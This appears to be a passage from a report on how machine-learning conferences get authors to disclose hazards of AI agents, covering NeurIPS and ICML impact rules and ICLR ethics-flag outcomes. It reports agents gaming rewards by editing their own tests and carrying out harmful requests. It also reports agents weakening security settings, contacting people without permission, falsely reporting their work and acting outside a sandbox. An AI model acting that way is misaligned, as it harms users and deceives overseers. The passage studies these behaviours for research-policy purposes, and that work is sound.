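Level four is harder, partly because ACL Rolling Review forbids authors to introduce new results in the limitations section and may reject papers that do. If the Mender team had counted how often the agent edited a test, they would have had to report the count in the main text, where it would compete with the results they wanted to highlight, or in an appendix, which reviewers do not have to read. The restriction exists to stop authors from using the limitations section to get around the page limit. A small exemption for measurements of harm would remove this obstacle, though it would require some policing.

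Researchers in this field can measure such hazards. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, used an existing set of 4,050 tests in which a coding agent receives harmful code or a request to write some, for example to delete sensitive files. A basic agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused in 18% of tests and carried out the intended harm in 70%. When the researchers had the agent diagram the causes and consequences of its possible actions and consult the diagram before acting, refusals rose to 47% and successful harm fell to 42%.

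The paper also reports a drawback from a separate test on phones, where some agents completed up to 14% fewer harmless tasks, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages. It reaches level five for this hazard because it measures the harm and changes the method in response.

But Hahm and colleagues were writing about safety, so these numbers were their main result. In a capability paper, the same 70% would be embarrassing, and nobody would have asked for it. An optional ethics section does not solve this, because a paper can fill it with generalities, as *Contextual Experience Replay* did.

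ACL can be strict about things its chairs can check. In 2026 it rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after software and then human experts found that they cited works that did not exist. A missing limitations heading is even easier to spot, but a hazard left out of the section is harder to detect. A chair who reads that Mender was tested only on Python projects has no way of knowing whether its authors also saw it rewrite a test.

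## How agent and reinforcement-learning papers answer NeurIPS and ICML today

Many papers on agents and reinforcement learning go to general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Both now require every author to respond to a question about societal impact, NeurIPS through a checklist and ICML through a written statement. Authors can satisfy either requirement without naming a hazard.

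### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS rejects any submission that omits its checklist, before reviewers see it. Authors answer each of the 16 questions with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify it in a sentence or two. Question 10 is whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts of the work performed". The 2021 version covered only negative impacts. Question 11 is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets.

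The guidance on question 10 is more relevant to agents than the question itself. Its suggested remedies include controlled access to models and "mechanisms to monitor how a system learns from feedback over time". The second remedy would fairly describe checking a reinforcement-learning run for reward hacking, which the guidance never mentions.

The guidance also exempts general methods, since a paper needs to discuss a harm only if there is a "direct path" to it from the work. A paper on a better image generator should point out that people could use it for deepfakes, but a paper on a generic algorithm for training neural networks doesn't need to point out that it would help someone train a deepfake model faster.

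Authors risk little by answering "no" or "N/A", because NeurIPS generally does not treat either as grounds for rejection. It warns that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably when the question is whether the paper's claims match its results or whether others could reproduce its experiments, but it gives no such warning about impact. "N/A" is also ambiguous, and readers can tell what the authors meant by it only from the justification. In the general instructions it can mean that a question does not apply or that the information is not available, while under question 10 it means that the work has no societal impact.

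The conference's code of ethics is more demanding. Under the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, researchers whose work could open security holes or cause serious accidents in real use should "take concrete steps to recommend or implement" protection. This rule plainly covers agents that operate a user's computer, and NeurIPS can reject a paper for violating the code or revoke its publication. But reviewers spend most of their effort judging quality, clarity, significance and originality, and the 2026 NeurIPS guidelines for those criteria mention neither safety nor harm to society.

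ICML requires an impact statement in a separate section at the end of each paper. If the work has only the well-known consequences of advancing machine learning, authors can copy two stock sentences, which say that the work aims to advance the field and has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether they have more to discuss, because ethics reviewers will see the statement if the paper is flagged. Those reviewers can only comment, but the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

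In 2020, NeurIPS supplied a stock sentence saying that the work had no foreseeable consequences. ICML's version says that there are many but names none, which is more candid but no more informative about the paper.

In its *Research Ethics*, ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss risks directly associated with their work, but they don't have to comprehensively address risks from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". ICML's *Publication Ethics* contained the same allowance in 2025. The journal TMLR expects authors to discuss negative impacts where applicable, but acknowledges that such impacts are often indirect because most papers present general-purpose methods.

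| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What authors must supply | Answers to a checklist | An impact statement |
| Least they can write | "No" or "N/A" with a short reason | Two stock sentences with no reason |
| Page limit | The checklist does not count, but a discussion in the main text does | The statement does not count |
| Treatment of general methods | Authors need not discuss indirect harms | Authors need not fully address speculative risks |

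### Two papers and two answers

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents on 37 kinds of small grid-based puzzle, such as finding the keys to coloured doors or herding sheep into a pen. Scores run from 0, for random moves, to 1, for a program written to solve the puzzle. The best agent, a small language model trained on 250,000 example moves from those programs, scored 0.447. Berseth released the benchmark, its code and the training data, and calls reinforcement learning for language models its most promising use.

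The paper's broader-impact paragraph is three sentences long. It says the benchmark may speed up progress on autonomous agents, which could help with assistive systems and scientific discovery but could also bring "risks from agents acting without adequate oversight". It also encourages anyone who develops agents in the benchmark to consider safety and alignment.

The paragraph names a real and relevant hazard, lack of oversight, but attributes it to agents in general and leaves the benchmark's users to deal with it, so it stays at level two, a general remark. By contrast, the paper lists six of its own technical limitations in an appendix, some with figures. For example, it concedes that longer training might change the reinforcement-learning results, but reports that scores had nearly levelled off on 36 of the 37 puzzles.

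An agent can't do much damage in a grid of coloured keys, so Berseth could hardly have measured the effects of poor oversight there. One puzzle, DeceptiveReward, comes close to a safety test because it includes misleading rewards meant to draw the agent away from its real goal. Berseth counts success on it as a sign of reasoning ability, but researchers studying reward hacking could also use the share of runs in which an agent followed the misleading rewards.

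Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, study a more abstract problem, which is how to get correct answers from a language model by asking it the same question several times. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's output is. A low temperature gives the most likely answer, and a high one gives more variety and more mistakes. If P is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

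1 − (1 − P)^K.

Orly and colleagues tested four existing models on programming, mathematics and questions about what people believe. The best mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K, the number of attempts. Much of that advantage disappeared when they chose the fixed temperature separately for each K.

The paper's checklist answers "N/A" to questions 10 and 11. The justification describes the paper as "foundational work" that releases no new model, dataset or capability and has "no direct negative societal impact beyond those of the models it studies". The paper releases code for sampling and grading answers.

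This answer is defensible under the NeurIPS guidance, since choosing a temperature is much more like a generic training algorithm than an image generator. Strictly speaking, "N/A" means the work has no societal impact, but the justification mentions one, reduced computing. The justification does, however, give readers a specific claim to dispute, unlike ICML's stock sentences.

The table adds two papers from earlier sections for comparison.

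| Paper | Subject | How it addresses impact | Most specific hazard | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berseth | Agentick, a benchmark for agents | A three-sentence paragraph | Agents acting without adequate oversight | 2 |
| Orly and colleagues | Sampling several answers from a model | "N/A", with a reason | None | 1 |
| *Contextual Experience Replay* | Agents that learn from earlier attempts | A section on ethics and broader impacts | More harm than from ordinary language models | 2 |
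| *MiMo-V2.6* | A company model trained by reinforcement learning | No heading for it | Reward hacking | 5, for reward hacking only |

These four papers are hand-picked, so they can't show how common each answer is. But the only one that changed its method in response to a hazard has no heading for impact.

### Why researchers leave harms out

Researchers rarely explain in their papers why they omit a hazard, but they do when asked. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, all of whom had built systems in their research and nine of whom worked mainly in AI. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

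The researchers thought about consequences when a form required it, such as a grant application or a conference ethics statement. This is some evidence for compulsory questions, but the questions usually came too late to affect the project. One doctoral student said that a statement makes researchers think about consequences "when they are writing" and not when they design their studies.

The interviewees gave several reasons for not looking for possible harms earlier. Some thought that good intentions made harm unlikely. Others relied on their university's ethics board, although American rules bar these boards from considering effects on society at large. Some left the question to policymakers or later users of the research.

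Another common reason was that an academic prototype was too obscure for anyone to misuse. One researcher said that people who wanted to mass-produce fake news "probably wouldn't even have used our model". Other interviews in the study undermine this reason. A researcher who released a demo with a preprint expected few visitors but received more than a million inputs designed to make the system fail. Of the 20 researchers interviewed, 18 could recall at least one project with unintended consequences.

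Thirteen of the 18 said those experiences affected later research decisions, such as adjusting a project, bringing in an expert or abandoning an idea. One changed topic after reading Reddit comments about the project. Researchers may be especially likely to remember what they did about a bad experience. Even so, these are level-five changes, which few authors have reported making in response to a conference form.

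The interviews predate today's agents. In the more recent IBM study by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, 35 developers ranked the risks of their own agent products. They gave priority to risks to the product, such as poor performance (14 developers), loss of users (13) and failures after launch (12), and ranked more distant harms, such as job losses, lower. One developer postponed work on the risk that an agent would exploit its users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map".

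Product developers have different incentives from researchers, and all 35 of these developers worked for one company. But if researchers who write capability papers also focus mainly on whatever lowers performance, they will tend to overlook reward hacking, because an agent that edits its own tests scores higher until someone detects the edits.

In the IBM interviews, 22 developers said that precautions made engineering more expensive, and 12 said that precautions reduced what the agent could do. An academic team trying to beat a benchmark score is unlikely to find these drawbacks easier to accept.

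### General methods and particular training runs

The best reason for leaving out a discussion of harm is that the method is general. Sampling several answers can help a chemist, a student or a fraudster, and a list of everyone it might help would be the kind of filler that critics of the 2020 statements complained about. Both conferences are right not to require one.

The exemption is weaker when the method runs an agent. The formula for K attempts applies to failures as well as successes. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something destructive on each attempt, the chance that it happens at least once in 1,000 independent attempts is 63%. A user can ignore a bad written answer, but an agent that runs commands on a real computer may already have deleted something by the time the user discards its attempt. Orly and colleagues avoid this problem because they graded written answers,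 but anyone who applied their method to agents would have to address it.

A paper on reinforcement learning for language models usually presents an algorithm and reports the results of training a particular model with it. The algorithm may well be general, but the training run is specific to its model, tasks and environment.

Suppose the imaginary coding agent Mender edited a test in 43 of 1,000 attempts during training. ICML makes an allowance for risks from uses that authors could not foresee or could only speculate about. That allowance does not cover Mender's edits, because they happened in the authors' own experiment, and neither does the NeurIPS exemption for generic algorithms. But neither conference asks directly what an agent did during training, so authors can easily conclude that a question about "societal impact" does not apply to such behavior.

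A better question would be whether the researchers observed their system gaming its reward or exceeding its permissions, and how they checked. Researchers whose work is purely theoretical could honestly answer "not applicable." Everyone else would have to answer from their records rather than with general remarks about technology.

### Whether the underlying model carries the risk

Authors who build on someone else's model can argue that any danger was already present in that model. Orly and colleagues make a version of this argument when they rule out impacts beyond those of the models they study. The argument suits a paper that changes only a sampling setting. For agents, researchers can test it by keeping the model the same and changing the software around it.

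In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks, such as reading a file or finding information on a web page, and then introduced an everyday error, such as a missing file or a website that refused further requests. Nobody attacked the agents or asked for anything harmful. The researchers recorded what each agent did to get around the error, and a language model labelled the records using categories and severity guidelines that the researchers had refined by hand.

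In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (65%), the agent took at least one action of medium or high severity, such as searching through unrelated files or weakening a security setting. In half of these incidents, it did not tell the user what it had done. The researchers chose tasks and errors to test the agents' restraint and gave several agents full access to the system, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. Companies have also released newer models since.

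The differences between agent systems are most directly relevant to the argument about the underlying model. In this table, each system had 120 runs, all with GPT-5 and the same kind of error, a web page that did not exist.

| Behaviour of medium or high severity | Claw Code | Codex | HAL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting other people without permission | 0 | 40 | 65 | 8 |
| Making false or unsupported claims in the final report | 2 | 80 | 2 | 1 |
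| Weakening the security of a connection | 37 | 3 | 4 | 26 |

An agent's builders add or remove risks even if they never change the model's parameters. If the risk came only from the model, the numbers in each row would be similar, but Codex made false or unsupported claims in 80 cases and the other three systems did so in five altogether. No system was best on all three measures, so a developer can't simply choose the safest one.

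The results in *Agentick* point the same way, although Berseth measured ability, not safety. A prompt that made one small model reason before each move raised its score from 0.023 to 0.228, and further training on examples raised it to 0.447. Researchers who take credit for such gains over the original model can hardly attribute all the rest of the agent's behaviour to that model.

In the study by Lee and colleagues, 14 of the 35 developers made this kind of assumption, judging some risks partly by how much they trusted the model, tools and other components their product was built on. One worried less about agents inventing commands because, with the larger models, they "don't hallucinate anymore".

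### Leaving safety to the specialists

The last reason papers omit safety is that other people study it. ICML's list of topics also puts reinforcement learning and safety in separate entries, with safety under "trustworthy machine learning". There is a strong case for dividing the work this way.

*Agent Meltdowns* shows how specialists can compare agent systems. It put five of them through the same kinds of error and judged them by the same definitions. If each system's builders had written their own safety section, they would probably have chosen different tests, making the results impossible to compare. Independent researchers also have no stake in making a particular agent look good. The study cost about $1,400 in computing and model fees, and the team released its testing environment.

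Authors may also lack the expertise to assess safety. A new faculty member told Do and colleagues about feeling responsible for anticipating harm but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". Fifty capability papers with a hasty paragraph on safety would be less useful than one careful safety study. When anyone can run the finished agent, leaving that study to specialists probably works better than asking every author to do everything.

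*Agent Meltdowns* shows how finished agents behave, but outsiders usually can't see the training attempts that produced a model. At MiMo-V2.6's rate of about 25,000 attempts per adjustment, 100 adjustments would involve 2.5 million attempts. If a model found a shortcut early in training and its developers blocked it, the finished version might never use that shortcut again. Only the developers could report how often the model had used it, how they noticed, and whether the fix worked. Similarly, only the team that ran ROME could report that it had acted outside its sandbox.

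This knowledge is easily lost. Teams delete logs, and early versions of a model may never leave the company or laboratory, so a specialist who arrives a year later with a good test has nothing to run it on.

Builders also can't count on publishing the information separately. NeurIPS accepts papers whose main contribution is a negative result, but only if the result is surprising and the analysis goes deeper than observing that an experiment went wrong. A plain count of how often Mender edited its tests would probably not qualify, so the count may not appear anywhere if the paper that presents Mender leaves it out.

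It would be sensible to leave general safety tests to specialists and have builders report what only they could observe. Space is not much of an obstacle at NeurIPS, because the evidence for a checklist answer can go in an appendix, which has no page limit. Mender would need only a few lines to report how many attempts were inspected, how they were chosen and how many involved an edited test.

Benchmark designers could also help, because many agents are tested on their benchmarks. Agentick's public leaderboard lists each agent's scores along with details such as model size and prompt style. A benchmark in which agents can do real damage could include a column for that damage. Developers who wanted a place on the leaderboard would then have to measure some aspect of safety, even if their conference didn't require it.

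### Counting what authors write

Hand-picked papers can't show what most authors do. There is better evidence for AI music research. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) covers statements from two conferences with contrasting rules and from a set of prominent papers.

| Papers | Rule | Papers with a statement |
|---|---|---|
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional extra page | 37 of 133 (28%) |
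| NIME 2024 and 2025, papers that mention AI | Compulsory | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| Prominent music-generation papers | Various | 13 of 25 (52%) |

At ISMIR, only 29 papers (22%) used the extra page to discuss possible harms. Most of the other statements did little more than report that an ethics board had approved the project. The median statement was 148 words, close to the 138 words that Ashurst and colleagues found at NeurIPS in 2020.

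Almost all NIME papers complied with the requirement, but few went much beyond the topics its instructions name, which are funding, conflicts of interest, informed consent and animal welfare. The two conferences attract different kinds of work, so the rule may not explain the whole gap between 28% and 98%. Still, the result fits what happened at NeurIPS, where most authors stopped writing statements once they became optional. A requirement can get authors to write a statement, and the wording of the instructions strongly influences what they write.

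Barnett and colleagues also suspect that companies avoid awkward subjects. Twenty of the 25 prominent papers had at least one author from industry. Only two of the 13 statements in that group mentioned copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 at ISMIR that discussed harms. But when papers without a statement are included, the shares are nearly equal, at 8% of the prominent papers and 10% of those at ISMIR. Copyright may also matter less to the many ISMIR papers that do not generate music. It is unclear from these figures whether industry authors are more evasive.

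The same researchers want audio conferences to require a dedicated ethics page and to include good examples in the call for papers. They also urge NeurIPS to reconsider its checklist, which they call "long and tedious" and believe readers never see. NeurIPS does publish the answers with each paper, but places them after the references and any appendices, where few people are likely to look.

None of the counts in earlier sections gives the share of agent papers at NeurIPS or ICML that name a hazard, or the share that measure one.

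A researcher could produce that figure from the public NeurIPS checklists and from ICML's records, which include the original submission, reviews and final version of each paper it accepts in 2026. The researcher could place every agent paper on the five-level scale and see whether its impact statement changed during review. A count of how many authors simply copied ICML's two stock sentences would also be useful.

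## Ethics flags at ICLR from 2022 to 2026 and what authors changed afterwards

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a large machine-learning conference. Its records show what authors do after a reviewer raises an ethical concern, because ICLR puts every submission online with its reviews and does not let authors delete withdrawn papers. NeurIPS and ICML, by contrast, release a rejected paper only if its authors agree.

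In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed papers with ethics flags that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. In 83% of the cases they could trace, the authors released a later version without changing the part of the research the reviewer had objected to.

### From a flag to an ethics review

Every ICLR reviewer states on the review form whether the paper may violate the conference's code of ethics and, if so, why. If a reviewer flags a paper, the area chair, who oversees its reviews, resolves the case with the programme chairs and an ethics board. Authors can address such concerns in an optional ethics statement of up to one page, which does not count towards the page limit.

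Most flags do not lead to a detailed ethics review. *Ethics Review Process for ICLR 2023* describes how the conference's five programme chairs went through 190 flagged papers and decided which ones to send to an ethics committee. The chairs handled plagiarism cases themselves, as well as papers on potentially biased technology, such as language models, if nobody had deployed it and they saw no immediate harm. A paper on an agent that had only run in a laboratory might well have stayed with the chairs under that rule.

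The committee discussed at least 20 papers in detail. It gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10 and looked at lower-scoring ones only if the chairs were considering accepting them. ICLR accepted five papers on condition that the authors addressed the committee's concerns. It accepted others after the authors clarified matters online, and rejected the rest on technical grounds.

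So a weak paper could receive a flag and a few sentences from one reviewer, but no advice from an ethics specialist. Such papers probably make up much of what Nishi and colleagues studied, at least for 2023. Their results mostly concern the effect of flags, and less so the effect of a full ethics review.

### A tenfold rise in flags

Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. Their 2021 data contain no flags. From 2022 to 2026, they found 2,498 flagged papers, and the annual number rose from 107 to 1,100.

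Much of that rise comes from the conference's growth. The table combines flag counts with submission totals, which come from Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* for the earlier years and *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) for the latest.

| Year | Flagged papers | Submissions | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 107 | 3,422 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 190 | 4,955 | 3.8% |
| 2026 | 1,100 | 19,525 | 5.6% |

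The count rose tenfold, but the share did not quite double. Some of the increase in the share may have little to do with dangerous research. For 2026, ICLR required authors to disclose their use of language models and treated violations as breaches of its code of ethics. This gave reviewers a new reason to flag a paper if they suspected that a language model had written it.

Nishi and colleagues mention six categories of flag but do not say how many flags fell into each. The only breakdown for a recent year is an attendee's forum post, CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall*, which is weak evidence. According to the post, the most common concern was the legality of data, with 38 cases, and there were also substantial numbers of misuse and privacy concerns. Many flags had no details, and a few were false alarms.

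### What became of 446 papers

Of the 2,498 flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or team before resubmitting, so Nishi and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for variants of each title together with the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They ranked the 6,618 candidates by similarity, compared the top 601 with the original papers by hand, and confirmed 446 as later versions of the same project.

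For each pair, they found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and assigned the pair to one of five outcomes. "Procedures" cover matters such as consent, access, oversight and release, while "methods" cover data, models, evaluations and experimental design. A "mainly rhetorical" change alters the limitations, the discussion of harms or the paper's claims but leaves the technical work as it was.

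The last column of the table shows what each outcome might look like for Mender, the imaginary coding agent, if a reviewer had objected that it could edit the tests that determine its reward.

| Outcome | Papers | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% | The new version never mentions the problem |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34.3% | A new sentence warns that Mender can edit its tests |
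| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% | The authors count the edits and restrict access to the agent |
| Primarily procedures | 14 | 3.1% | The authors share Mender only with approved researchers |
| Primarily methods | 5 | 1.1% | The authors make the test files read-only and train Mender again |

There are two ways to add up these figures:

(57 + 14 + 5) / 446 = 76 / 446 = 17%

(446 − 217) / 446 = 229 / 446 = 51%

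The 17% is the share of later versions in which the authors had changed the research, or how they released it, in a way that addressed the concern. The 51% is the share with any visible response to it. The lower figure is the better measure of whether flags make research safer. The higher one is more relevant to whether flags change what authors report, because a warning that Mender can edit its tests is useful to a reader even if Mender still does it. About two fifths of the 83% who made no such change to the research or its release still rewrote something in response, so that group did not all ignore the flag.

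The share of papers that reached level five on the disclosure scale for the flagged hazard is probably below 17%, though neither figure measures it. Nishi and colleagues count a new safety evaluation as a change of method, but a new evaluation by itself reaches only level four.

Authors can sometimes resolve a flag just by changing the paper's wording. If a team had obtained its participants' consent but forgotten to say so, adding one sentence would be enough. Such cases may be fairly common. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 cases, and in six of them the authors were already following a relevant practice before the flag.

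### Concessions that disappeared after rejection

The 25 histories may help explain why so many authors did not change their research. In most, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, while the others wrote about technical problems. In at least one, the reviewer who raised it gave the paper a 6 and the others gave it a 4 or a 5. An author who wanted a better result next time had more to gain by addressing the other reviewers' technical criticisms.

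Authors nevertheless replied at length to ethical criticism in their rebuttals, the written responses they post while reviewers can still change their scores. Some rebuttals conceded part of the criticism, but the later version of the paper left the concession out. Nishi and colleagues attribute this to reviewers losing their leverage once the conference rejects the paper.

Authors have a strong incentive to please reviewers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that ICLR accepted 55.7% of the 2025 papers whose scores rose after the rebuttal, and 7.8% of those whose scores stayed the same. The papers that rose had also started higher, at 5.21 on average against 4.30, so good rebuttals don't account for the whole gap. Promising to discuss harms takes almost no effort at that stage, which may help explain why the NeurIPS authors whom Liu and colleagues studied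 were so ready to accept advice.

Nishi and colleagues do not say how many of the 25 histories contained a dropped concession, so it is hard to tell whether authors drop ethical promises more readily than other promises. *Commitment Checklist* (Chen and Gurevych, 2026) provides a rough baseline. It used language models to extract 84,739 promises from ICLR 2025 rebuttals, about 12 per paper, and to look for each one in the final version. About 24% were missing. Promises to add discussion, including of limitations and broader impacts, made up 16% of the missing ones. Chen and Gurevych suspect that authors leave such passages out to save space or to avoid drawing attention to weaknesses. Saving space does little to justify leaving out ethical points at ICLR, because the ethics statement does not count toward the page limit.

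The baseline is rough because the models' judgements were only about 75% accurate against human annotations, so the true share of missing promises could be well above or below 24%. The sample of 7,192 papers is also about twice the number that ICLR accepted that year, so it seems to include rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

For the interviews, Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers, and three agreed. All three described revision as something separate from the direction of their research:

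- One had mostly added tables and metrics, and said that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".
- Another called peer review "really about an editorial process". This team had cut the part that reviewers disliked and rewritten the introduction for computer scientists. It had also recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation.
- The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially as they were, and compared review to a "coin flip".

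Three volunteers cannot represent the researchers behind 446 papers. However, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the coin flip comparison is not just an exaggeration by someone whose paper was rejected. It analysed the two-committee experiment at NeurIPS 2021 and found that each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. The case of the 5,000 annotators also shows that a team can do much new research for its next submission without seeing the ethical criticism as the reason.

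### How much the 17% can show

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Authors often improve papers between submissions, and some of the 76 teams that changed their research would have done so without a flag. If, for example, 12% of similar unflagged papers also gained a relevant safeguard by their next version, the flag would account for only 5 of the 17 percentage points. The real figure for unflagged papers is unknown, so 17% is best read as an upper limit on the share of traced papers whose research changed because of the flag, provided that the coders missed few changes.

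Ethics flags depend heavily on who reads a paper, so it should be possible to build a comparison group. A researcher could find unflagged ICLR papers that raise the same concerns as the flagged ones and follow both groups to their next version. The two NeurIPS committees flagged 23 and 22 of 882 papers, with only three in common. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 (23 × 22 / 882), so flagging depends partly on the paper itself, but many papers with the same problem evidently go unflagged.

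The 446 traced papers may also not be typical of the 1,857 that ICLR rejected or the authors withdrew. They make up 24% of that total. If none of the other 1,411 projects changed in response to the flag, the overall share that changed would be 4%, and if all of them did, it would be 80%. Neither extreme is plausible, but there are reasons to expect some bias. The search favoured later versions with similar titles and abstracts, so it was more likely to miss projects that changed a lot, and it could not find abandoned ones. Dropping a harmful project is the largest change a flag could produce, and Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves it out.

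They also left out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, nearly all of which ICLR presumably accepted. These would be the best place to look for an effect, because organisers can make acceptance depend on a change, as ICLR and ACL both did in 2023. They make up 26% of all flagged papers, only slightly below the conference's usual acceptance rate of 27% to 32%, so a flag by itself seems to have barely reduced a paper's chance of acceptance.

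The 2026 papers need particular care because they account for 44% of all flags. Their authors had only a few months to release a new version before Nishi and colleagues finished the study. Someone also disrupted that year's discussion by exploiting a flaw in the reviewing website and releasing the names of authors and reviewers. ICLR froze the discussion, reset every score to its pre-rebuttal level and gave each paper a new area chair. An author who had conceded a point to win a higher score lost that score, although the new area chair could still consider the exchange.

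Four researchers sorted the papers by hand and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but the study does not report how often they agreed. Rhetorical changes can be hard to distinguish from changes of procedure. For example, if authors add a sentence promising to release their code only on request, the researchers have to decide whether to count it as a change of procedure or only of wording.

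### Flags on agent papers

Nishi and colleagues do not report agent papers separately or name any of the papers they traced. No other source seems to describe a flagged ICLR agent paper along with its reviews and later version, although the conference's public records probably include such papers.

Reviews without an ethics flag are easy to find. In a dataset of ICLR 2025 reviews on Hugging Face, the first review listed for DataEnvGym, a paper on agents that generate training data for another model, has no flag, and the field for details is empty. The paper's four reviewers gave it scores of 5, 6, 6 and 8. An agent that writes training examples may not raise much of an ethical issue, so the missing flag is not evidence of an oversight. But the form records so little when a reviewer has no concern that a reader cannot tell whether the reviewer considered what the agent might do wrong or just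 moved on to the next question.

The same form would put Mender at a disadvantage, because disclosing the edited tests would invite a flag that a less candid team would avoid. For flags to work on agent papers, a conference would need to protect teams that report their own agent's misbehaviour, much as ACL protects authors who admit limitations.

### Proposals and their costs

Nishi and colleagues mainly recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper. Authors would state the category of the flag and whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then examine the issue, while the ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not be told about the earlier review.

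The secrecy matters because knowing about an earlier rejection can lead reviewers to score a paper lower. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised trial in which 133 inexperienced reviewers each assessed one of 19 papers. Those who learned that another conference had rejected the paper scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). The trial included no experienced reviewers, who might be less easily swayed.

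Some conferences have required authors to disclose earlier rejections. In 2020 NeurIPS required them to declare what they had changed since the rejection, and IJCAI, another AI conference, made them attach the earlier reviews in full. ICLR's reviews are public, so a later conference could check whether an author had concealed a flag raised there, but it could not easily do so for a paper rejected by NeurIPS or ICML. ICLR's rules for 2027 require authors to state how they used AI, but not to disclose earlier flags.

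Carrying flags forward to the next conference would create more work for ethics reviewers and for authors whose papers were flagged by mistake. If the usual three quarters of the 1,100 papers flagged in 2026 went on to another conference, someone would have to reassess about 800 papers. NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers in 2021 for roughly a third as many. Some of that work would be wasted because, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, reviewers wrongly flag a substantial number of papers just because a section is missing. Authors would have to keep explaining these reviewers' mistakes. A sensible compromise would be to carry forward only flags that an area chair had confirmed and explained in writing.

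With that restriction, disclosure seems worth trying. If the NeurIPS experiment is any guide, a second panel has only about a 13% chance of flagging an unchanged paper that the first panel flagged. Without disclosure, an author who changes nothing will usually avoid a second flag.

Another proposal is to match ethics reviewers more closely to a paper's field, because authors dismiss criticism they regard as a misunderstanding. The evidence for this comes from two interviews, but the idea is plausible. A specialist in data privacy may not know that a coding agent can edit its own tests. Finding enough reviewers who do know is difficult, since many will be busy with technical reviews of other papers or will have a competing submission.

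The most ambitious proposal is to make authors submit their plans for ethics review before they can submit a full paper. The closest working example is Stanford's review of grant proposals, described earlier. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the first year the panel examined 41 proposals and asked for a further response from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones. Of the 23 small-project leaders who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their research design. Among those the panel had asked for a further response, 67% said so.

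These percentages are much higher than 17%, but they come from researchers' own accounts, while Nishi and colleagues compared documents. Twelve of the 35 leaders did not answer, and some applicants had chosen the grant programme because of its ethics review. Stanford could also withhold the money until a team had responded. A conference has no such power over a project it does not know about, and reviewing plans for close to 19,525 papers a year would take a very large panel.

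In one of the Stanford cases, a team wanted to build AI tutors that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that such a system could earn the most reward by concentrating on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those at risk of dropping out. The team agreed to work with experts in educational equity throughout the project. The case is encouraging for research on agents because the panel spotted a flaw in the reward before anyone had trained a system on it, when it was still easy to fix.

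Early review cannot anticipate every shortcut an agent will find, because many appear only during training. But an early reviewer could ask Mender's team to keep its training logs and to decide in advance how many attempts to inspect for edited tests. This is a small request before training begins, but the logs may be gone by the time a conference reviewer makes it.

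## DeepSeek-R1 before and after peer review at Nature

ICLR authors often dropped their ethical concessions once their papers were rejected and reviewers no longer had influence over them. Journal referees keep their influence for longer, because an editor can hold back a paper until its authors have answered the referees. The best-documented example is the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

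DeepSeek posted *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) on the preprint site arXiv on 22 January 2025 and released R1 as an open-weight model. Nature published a peer-reviewed version that September, and DeepSeek put a revised version on arXiv on 4 January 2026. The preprint had no safety evaluation, but the supplement to the Nature paper includes one about eleven pages long.

R1 was not an agent, since it could not use tools such as search engines. But its training method, which compares each of 16 attempts at a question with their average, strongly influenced later work. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the AI researcher Huan Sun suggests that R1 may have inspired almost all reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 up to that point.

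### Safety in the preprint

The contents list of the January preprint has no entry for safety or ethics. The limitations the preprint discusses are technical, such as language mixing and sensitivity to the wording of prompts.

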